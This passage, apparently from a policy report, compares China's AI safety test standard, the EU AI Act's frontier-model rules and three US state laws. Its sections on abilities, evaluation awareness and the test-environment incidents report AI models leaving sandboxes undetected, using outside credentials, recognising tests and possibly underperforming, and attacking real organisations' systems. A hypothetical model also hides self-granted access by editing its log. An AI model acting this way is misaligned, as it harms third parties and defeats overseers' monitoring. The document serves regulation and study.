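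The standard compares only the observed rate with the pass mark. The invented X-ray example above used a stricter rule, under which the whole confidence interval had to lie above the mark. A Chinese model would need about 918 passes to meet it. Under the standard's rule, a model with a true pass rate of 89% has about a 17% chance of scoring 900 or more on the manual check. The standard does not limit the number of attempts, and with five fresh samples from a very large bank, that model's chance of passing at least once rises to about 60%.

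The interval also assumes that the questions are independent. If they are as clustered as in the earlier example, the 1,000 questions give only as much precision as about 290 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 87% to 93%.

A more serious problem is that a company can train its model on the test questions. The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it, but it does not tell them to keep those questions out of the final test. The model could then score 98% and do much worse on new questions. Monthly updates help more if the company writes new questions than if it only rewords the old ones.

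Automated marking has a similar weakness. According to the appendix, providers generally use classification models both to filter training data and to judge answers. If a classifier does not recognise an insult as discriminatory, it will leave the insult in the training data and then pass answers that repeat it. The manual check is valuable because people may notice what the classifier missed.

### Failures that the average hides

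A sample of 1,000 questions measures common failures well but is much less useful for rare ones. A model that fails 20% of the questions has practically no chance of reaching 900 passes. If a model gives a catastrophic answer to 1 in 10,000 questions, there is about a 90% chance that the sample contains no such answer.

The scoring adds to the problem because it counts all failures equally. An answer that helps someone plan a massacre and one that repeats a stereotype about accountants each count as one failure out of 1,000 answers. A model can pass with up to 100 failures of any kind.

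A model can also pass the assessment while failing every question in a category. If a company's bank of 2,000 questions has only the minimum 140 on violations of other people's rights, or 7% of the bank, a model that fails all of them and passes everything else should score about 93%. The minimum for the two types of unreliable answers is only 40 questions, or 2% of the bank, so a medical chatbot could get all of those wrong and still score about 98%.

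The standard requires extra protection, "appropriate to the level of risk", for services in medicine, counselling, finance, public security and critical infrastructure. This is the main way its requirements increase with the possible harm, but the provider chooses the protection and the 90% floor stays the same. Separate pass marks would be stricter. For example, a regulator could require zero failures in 300 independent questions about self-harm, which by the rule of three would rule out a failure rate above about 1%.

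Companies must assess their models again after "important" updates, though the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard does not define the word. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new versions quickly.

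### The method and the choice of what to forbid

The first group of risks includes political speech that would be legal in many countries. An accurate account of a famine or a crackdown could fail the test if the assessor decided that it harmed the national image. A high score therefore partly measures how well a company has censored its model, and the score alone does not show how much of it reflects censorship rather than protection from fraud, discrimination or injury.

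The testing method can be used without China's political content. A health regulator could fill the same kind of bank with questions about drug doses, have pharmacists mark answers to a random sample, and check that the model doesn't refuse ordinary questions. A government that rejects China's list of risks could still copy the minimum number of questions per risk, the monthly updates and the paired refusal tests. It would be better to publish the results too, because the Cyberspace Administration of China's announcement gives the number of approved services but no scores, so users cannot tell whether a model passed barely or easily.

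The standard also sets a higher minimum number of test questions for political risks than for most physical ones. A provider needs at least 50 questions on separatism and at least 20 on harm to people's physical or mental health.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and approved models

In its 2024 document, TC260 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. None of these appears by name among the 31 risks, so a provider could pass without asking its model any questions about nerve agents. The 2025 standard omits the warning and still does not list these risks. Weapon instructions might count as promoting terrorism or endangering health, but the provider decides whether to test for them.

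A question bank would be a weak test of these risks anyway. It shows whether a model gives a forbidden answer when asked directly, but not what a skilled attacker could get out of the model or whether the model could break into a computer network as an agent. The EU's rules for the most capable models require tests for dangerous capabilities, which are meant to find out both.

American government tests of DeepSeek's models show how large the difference can be. DeepSeek offers its chatbot to the Chinese public, so the filing rules apply to it. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety training. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%.

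Despite this result, R1-0528 might still have passed the Chinese test, which does not call for jailbreaks. The testers also ran DeepSeek's models on their own servers, without the filters DeepSeek uses in its Chinese service, and DeepSeek has released newer models since. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without filters, and a 90% pass rate on direct questions is weak evidence of how such a model responds to someone trying to misuse it.

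## The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models

Unlike China's standard, the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to investigate how much a model could help a skilled attacker and what it might do when working alone as an agent. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

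### Why a list of uses is not enough

The Act's high-risk rules are based on a system's intended purpose. The provider of the gas software knows that it will control pressure, so the provider can work out what happens if the pressure is wrong. A general-purpose model has no such specific purpose. The same model might translate a recipe, repair a bank's payment software and answer a question about nerve agents. A capable model may also be able to help with an attack on a power grid, which a list of products and their uses will not include because no company sells software for that.

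The Act regulates the model as well as the systems that companies build on it. All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, such as documentation, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have more. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for providers, lists three essential features of a systemic risk: it comes specifically from capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and it can spread at scale through the companies that build on the model.

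### The computation threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Engineers estimate this number by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the pieces of text in its training data, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion pieces of text takes about

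6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24

operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion pieces the total is 1.02 × 10^25 and the presumption applies, although users could hardly tell the two models apart. The provider must then notify the Commission, but it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

Computation is a convenient measure because a company knows how much it has used while it is still training the model, before anyone can test the finished version. More computation has also generally produced more capable models. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a model under the threshold today may be as capable as one that was well over it two years ago. A model can also become more capable after training if it gets better tools or more time to reason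 about each problem. The amount of computation is also a poor guide to how many people will use a model or whether it tends to deceive them.

The threshold may also cover too many models. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the final text, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures based on capability, and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

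### From Article 55 to an assessment

Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties but does not prescribe how to carry them out. Providers must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing its Safety and Security chapter is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must show compliance another way. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers covered by Article 55. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

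A provider that signs begins by writing a safety framework, which explains how it will assess risks, what level of risk it will accept, and what it will do as its models become more dangerous.

The company begins by identifying the systemic risks. Every signatory to the Code must examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model. The company must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

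It then writes scenarios for each risk. One for cyberattacks might describe a small criminal group that uses the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and lock patient records. Testers use the scenario to decide what to measure, in this case whether the model can find such flaws and how much expertise the criminals would still need.

The company next evaluates the model with methods that are at least state of the art. These must include open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody predicted. The company then uses the results and other evidence to estimate how probable and severe the harm is. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

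The company compares the result with acceptance levels it set in advance. For the four named risks, the Code requires measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier the model has not reached. Otherwise, a company could write a scale that stopped at its own model's level.

The company must also leave a safety margin. Suppose its highest tier for cyberattacks starts at 50 solved tasks out of 100 and the model solves 45. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 55%, so the model may already belong in that tier, and better tools could soon raise its score to 50. The Code requires the margin to allow for such uncertainty but doesn't specify how large it must be.

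If the risk is too high, the company may not proceed. It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers or give access only to vetted users. These safeguards must withstand attempts to get round them. The company must also protect the model from theft by outside groups. The Code describes these groups as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

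Finally, the company sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, by the day it releases the model. The report must justify the decision to proceed and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, so officials can read what the model did. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, though some bills in the US Congress would give a regulator that power.

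### Updates and incident reports

The Code combines fixed intervals with reassessment triggers:

| Event | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Development reaches a point that the framework names, such as an amount of computation | Run lighter tests |
| The provider deliberately changes the model so that the case for accepting its risks may no longer hold | Complete a new full assessment and update the Model Report before releasing the change |
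| Something else weakens that case, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a better testing method | Update the Model Report within a reasonable time |
| Six months pass | Send an updated Model Report for its most capable models on the market |
| Twelve months pass | Check whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it |

This is much stricter than the "regular" review that the Act requires for high-risk systems. However, the provider can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment. A provider may also have to reassess a model after a near miss, whereas the gas company's near misses count only if the provider's monitoring plan captures them.

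The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm, and runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved:

| Result | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

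A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to start the reporting period. The provider must then report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

### When a light test must lead to a deeper one

Thorough evaluations can take weeks and require simulated networks, specialist staff and a lot of computation. EU law forbids regulators from imposing burdens that are disproportionate to their purpose. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to AI evaluations in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the AI Office, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

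A regulator may require a test only if it is suitable, necessary and balanced. A suitable test gives enough information about the risk. To do so, it must resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in ability, measure something relevant to the harm and follow sound methods. A test is necessary if no cheaper or less intrusive test would give as much information. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh the value of the information.

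Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with a test that takes few resources. If a model clearly fails an easy version of a task, it is unlikely to succeed at the real one, and the testers can stop. They should move to a harder test if the result is inconclusive or points to a higher risk, or if the model scores so well that the test can no longer measure its ability. They finish when they are confident enough in their estimate. The Code requires signatories to escalate in this way, widening or deepening their assessment depending on what they learn from lighter tests, monitoring and incidents.

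Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find unknown flaws in software. The cheapest of three tests, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. BountyBench is closer to the work of human experts and covers more kinds of task. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most. If a model solves only 1 of 40 tasks in the cheapest test, the company can probably stop testing. If the model solves 39, the company has to use one of the harder tests, because the cheapest one gives too much help to show how dangerous the model is.

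This procedure relies on the model performing as well as it can. If a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, the company will stop investigating after the quick test when it should continue. The Code's definition of deception includes this behaviour. A company with a model near the frontier would be wise not to rely on a single quick test.

### Outside evaluators

Signatories must have outside evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The evaluators must be financially and managerially independent of the company. The company must explain its choice to the AI Office and give it any available reports.

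After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access for further research. The evaluators get the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any reasoning text these versions write while working. The company may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without their permission or punish them for publishing, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

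Outside reviews have not always had this much freedom. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written by staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The reviewers had only the report to go on, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto makes published reviews hard for the public to interpret, just as New York's hiring audits are hard to interpret when employers can withhold the bad ones.

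### Measuring abilities and tendencies

A dangerous ability and a dangerous tendency need different tests. To measure ability, testers weaken the safeguards, give the model good tools and plenty of time, and see what it can do. They may also compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. If 12 of 40 novices complete a difficult laboratory exercise with the model and 4 of 40 complete it without, the success rate is three times as high with the model.

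To measure a tendency, testers create a situation in which the model could do something harmful and count how often it does. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

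Anthropic published similar results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Its testers ran the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment that limits which files and systems a program can reach. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The figure was 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

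The model's 3.1% rate of misbehavior applies to weak sandboxes, not to ordinary tasks. Suppose a company gives its agents a million tasks a year and 1 in 1,000 offers a similar opportunity. Agents would exceed their limits 31 times a year at a rate of 3.1%, compared with 390 times at 39%. The improvement is large, but 31 could still be too many if one incident reached a hospital's network.

To measure ability, UK AISI told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a program monitored their actions. In the least protected setup, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to Phoenix Technology's Chinese-language account of the tests. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. Together with Anthropic's figures, this suggests that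 Mythos 5.2 seldom leaves a sandbox on its own but is hard to catch if someone persuades it to.

### When the model suspects a test

A low rate is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. In another UK AISI exercise, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend (UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)). Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

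It is a serious problem for a legal test. The Code requires evaluations to have "external validity", which means that the results must be a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Suppose a company runs 3,000 independent scenarios and the model does nothing harmful. By the rule of three, the rate of harmful behaviour is below 1 in 1,000. But if the model considers that it may be in a test in 96% of them, only 120 scenarios show how it behaves when it does not. A clean record in 120 trials rules out only rates above

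3 / 120 = 2.5%

which is 25 times as high.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still act as it would anywhere else. It may also have the same suspicion during real work, which would make the tests more representative. A regulator needs to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic has not reported this. The company's audit linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that the company gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

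Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. UK AISI built a simulated coding assistant that substantially reduced how often models considered whether they were being tested, compared with an existing tool. It also ran tasks from its staff's real use of an AI coding agent in the simulation, which helps separate suspicion about the task from suspicion about the surroundings. A regulator could also ask companies to report results at different levels of suspicion. If harmful behaviour rose from 3% to 12% as suspicion fell, the company should use the 12% figure to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

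Testers also read the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, but this method is becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much silently could also plan something harmful without any sign of it in the text. Under the Code, a company has to tell the AI Office about material changes of this kind, such as reasoning becoming harder for people to read.

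### The agents that left their test environments

A model can also behave worse because it believes it is in a test. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations.

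Anthropic's testers had asked the models to break into simulated computers and told them they had no internet access, but because of a configuration error, the models did have access. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed the intrusion, so victims' reports would not have revealed it. Anthropic's own review also missed a fourth case, from January, which the company found in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

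UK AISI tested Mythos 5 with internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside its task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the end of September, with monitoring during the tests and tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

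At first, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had said they believed everything was simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic regretted relying on what the models said. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. The company concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue.

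Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reached a similar conclusion about the UK AISI incident. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models and recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes its surroundings as a simulation. A company following the Code should therefore not dismiss a bad result because the model said it was only a test.

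The incidents also show how an average can hide a dangerous situation. The overall rate was six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in about 30% of cases. Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits, and its pre-release audits had not revealed the problem. Thousands more ordinary tests would probably have missed it too. Someone had to think of the situation first, which is why the Code's requirements for scenarios and open-ended testing matter more than the number of tests.

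### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and restrict their sale in the EU. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A small developer with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

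Using these powers requires people who can find faults in a frontier company's evidence. In 2025, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and recruit faster. They also wanted a separate team to follow developments in AI, because the office's employees were too busy with urgent deadlines to do so.

The rules were first tested in October. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, describes a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. The office considered the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

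Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

### Does the research exemption cover internal testing?

Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no case because both companies' incidents happened during testing. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act still covers testing "in real world conditions", but defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A laboratory test that accidentally reaches the internet hardly fits that definition.

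People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports this view to some extent, since it includes risks that arise from a model's development. The Code also covers a model's whole life, including before release. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act, so the companies can argue that the exemption takes priority.

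There are good reasons for an exemption. Developers have to run dangerous tests to find out whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic discovered its incidents by checking its own records, and if every such discovery could lead to a fine, companies might look less carefully. However, the organisations whose systems the models entered suffered the same intrusion whether or not the model was on sale. Before release, testers often remove a model's safeguards, so it may be at its most dangerous while the exemption applies.

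The answer also affects the reporting deadlines. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July. If the Code's five-day limit for cyberattacks applied, it ran out on 29 July, a day before the company's public disclosure. The disclosure doesn't mention a report to the AI Office, though Anthropic may have made one privately.

Even under a broad exemption, the Commission could still examine models that companies later sell. When Anthropic put Mythos 5 on the market, it had to justify the model's risks, and an attack during testing would be relevant evidence. The Commission could ask whether Anthropic's assessment had looked for such behaviour and whether the company updated it afterwards. But one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was an internal research model. If the exemption covers all internal testing, a company that never releases such a model might have no duty under Article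 55 to report what the model does. California's frontier-model law deals with internal use directly.

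## California, New York and Illinois: safety frameworks and regular reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report on the models they release and on those that only their own staff use. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start to apply in 2027. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

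### Which developers and which harms

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations", ten times the EU's threshold. Later training counts towards the total, so a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and another 2 × 10^25 to refine is covered.

Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue must still publish basic facts about the model at release, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the Act's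 civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the start-up would not face one for breaking the reporting rules.

The framework has to deal with catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

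- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Risk from information a model provides is also excluded if people can find that information in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

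This definition covers dangerous outputs but leaves out most faulty ones. If a chatbot gave wrong drug doses to 60 patients over a year and all of them died, the definition would not cover the deaths, because they would not come from a single incident and giving bad advice is not on the list. The EU's code of practice also requires developers to examine harmful manipulation, which SB 53 omits.

### What a large developer must write

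The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for recognising dangerous capabilities, safeguards for models that reach those thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, protection of unreleased models from theft, and incident response. It must also cover the risks of internal use, such as a model evading the company's oversight. The statute does not set thresholds or specify tests or safeguards.

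The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

The developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases each new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may leave out trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

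The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it gives the office in writing. The word "any" leaves a gap, because a developer that makes no assessments in a quarter has nothing to summarise. Its safety framework may commit it to regular assessments, but the developer writes that framework itself.

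The office receives less information than its EU counterpart. Under SB 53, the state gets only summaries, whereas the EU's code also provides samples from the evaluations. The Act does not authorize the office to inspect developers or test models.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too.

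Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

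The last of the four kinds, which excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, is the only one a developer may have to report before anyone is harmed. If a foreign government stole a frontier model, the developer would have no duty to report the theft unless someone was hurt. Under the EU's code, the developer would have to report the same theft within five days.

Staff may see problems that never become reportable incidents. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the authorities or to certain people in the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that retaliation contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

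These protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on the safety team qualifies, but an accountant who notices that the company has cancelled its outside evaluations probably does not. California's general whistleblower law still protects an accountant who reports a breach. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing the group.

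The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, hides an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in less than an hour, and could face a fine of $300 million under the EU's rules.

### New York's law after the amendment

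Accounts of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act contradict each other because the governor signed two versions. The first became law on 19 December 2025, and an amendment followed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amendment repealed and replaced the original text.

New York's original act would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), changes this to 1 January 2027, the date also given in the state's published code. The original covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The amended statute has no cost condition, and its catastrophe threshold is more than 50 people, as in California.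 As late as July 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still listed the cost condition and a threshold of 100 people.

Most of the new text copies SB 53, but developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The period starts when they determine that an incident has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe that one has. They must also summarise their internal-use assessments every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule.

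The amendment also creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office naming their main owners and contact people, and they share its running costs. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. It can therefore respond to a weakness in the reports without waiting for the legislature. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no such general power.

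### The Illinois audit

Illinois went further than California and New York on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the first state law to require a yearly third-party audit of large frontier developers. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
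|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Different schedule for internal-use summaries | Developer decides | Office must agree | Agency must agree |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

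The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety and may see unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

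These rules avoid some weaknesses of New York City's hiring audits. An employer there can avoid publishing a bad audit by keeping quiet about its software, whereas a large frontier developer is easy to identify and faces a penalty if it doesn't publish a report. But Illinois, like New York City, lets the company choose and pay its auditor, and the Indian pollution experiment suggests that this makes audits less truthful.

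The audit is also limited to whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and reports, and to the internal controls meant to ensure compliance. If a framework promises one easy test and the developer runs it, the auditor can report full compliance.

### One model through 2028

2028 will be the first year in which every duty in the three laws applies, unless a federal law overrides them. Suppose a developer with $3 billion in revenue works in all three states and already has a framework. In January it starts training a model that will take 3 × 10^26 operations. In March its engineers start using an early version to write code. It releases the model on 1 June, and on 1 September it adds a version that can operate a computer by itself.

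On 3 October at 9 a.m., an engineer discovers that the copy of a company's AI model used internally edited its activity log to hide that it had given itself access to the training computers. Nobody is hurt. The company concludes that the deception shows a materially higher risk of the model evading control on a catastrophic scale, so the event counts as a critical safety incident.

| When | Document | Recipient | Deadline |
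|---|---|---|---|
| Before work on the model in New York or Illinois | Disclosure statement | New York's office; Illinois agency | Renew every two years in New York and every year in Illinois |
| All year | Safety framework | Public | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days |
| From March | Summary of any internal-use assessment | California's Office of Emergency Services; New York's office; Illinois agency | Every three months, or on another permitted schedule |
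| Release, 1 June | Transparency report | Public | 1 June |
| Major update, 1 September | New transparency report | Public | 1 September |
| Incident, 3 October | Incident report | New York's office; Illinois agency and attorney general | 6 October, 9 a.m. |
| Same incident | Incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services | 18 October |
| Audit report arrives, 1 December | Summary and redacted report | Public; Illinois agency and attorney general | 31 December |

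If the model had also put someone in imminent danger, the developer would have had until 9 a.m. on 4 October to alert a suitable authority.

Several of these deadlines depend on the developer's judgement. The September report is due only if the update is a substantial modification, and the framework explains how the developer decides this. The October reports are due only if the edited log shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so a company that considered the edit an ordinary software fault would not have to file them. An employee who disagreed could go to the attorney general. The auditor might also ask about the log in December, although the section it audits does not include incident reporting.

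### A standard that the developer writes for itself

The three states let each company set its own safety standard and penalize it for not following that standard. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, defended this approach in November 2026 in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). *Trust but Verify* argues that lawmakers may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, but may expose society to serious risks if they wait. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, it argues, the state should trust them to design their own practices but require them to disclose the evidence. Public bodies can then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use the findings in later laws.

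This is the usual argument for management-based rules, and it applies well to frontier models. If a legislature had prescribed a particular test in 2024, today's models could probably pass it easily or recognise it as a test.

Singer and colleagues want California to build on SB 53 by strengthening outside evaluation, ensuring the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. One writer has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives the reports, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI. Carnegie discloses these moves. They do not make the argument wrong, but people who work for the regulated companies or the regulator have a stake in how the law develops.

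One objection to these laws is that they allow weak frameworks. Suppose one developer promises that 40 outside experts will try to get help with biological weapons from every model, and that it will delay the release if more than two succeed. A second developer promises only to "consider appropriate testing". If the first uses 35 experts, it has broken its framework and can be fined up to $1 million. The second can hold a short meeting, run no tests and still comply, so a careful lawyer would advise both to write vaguely.

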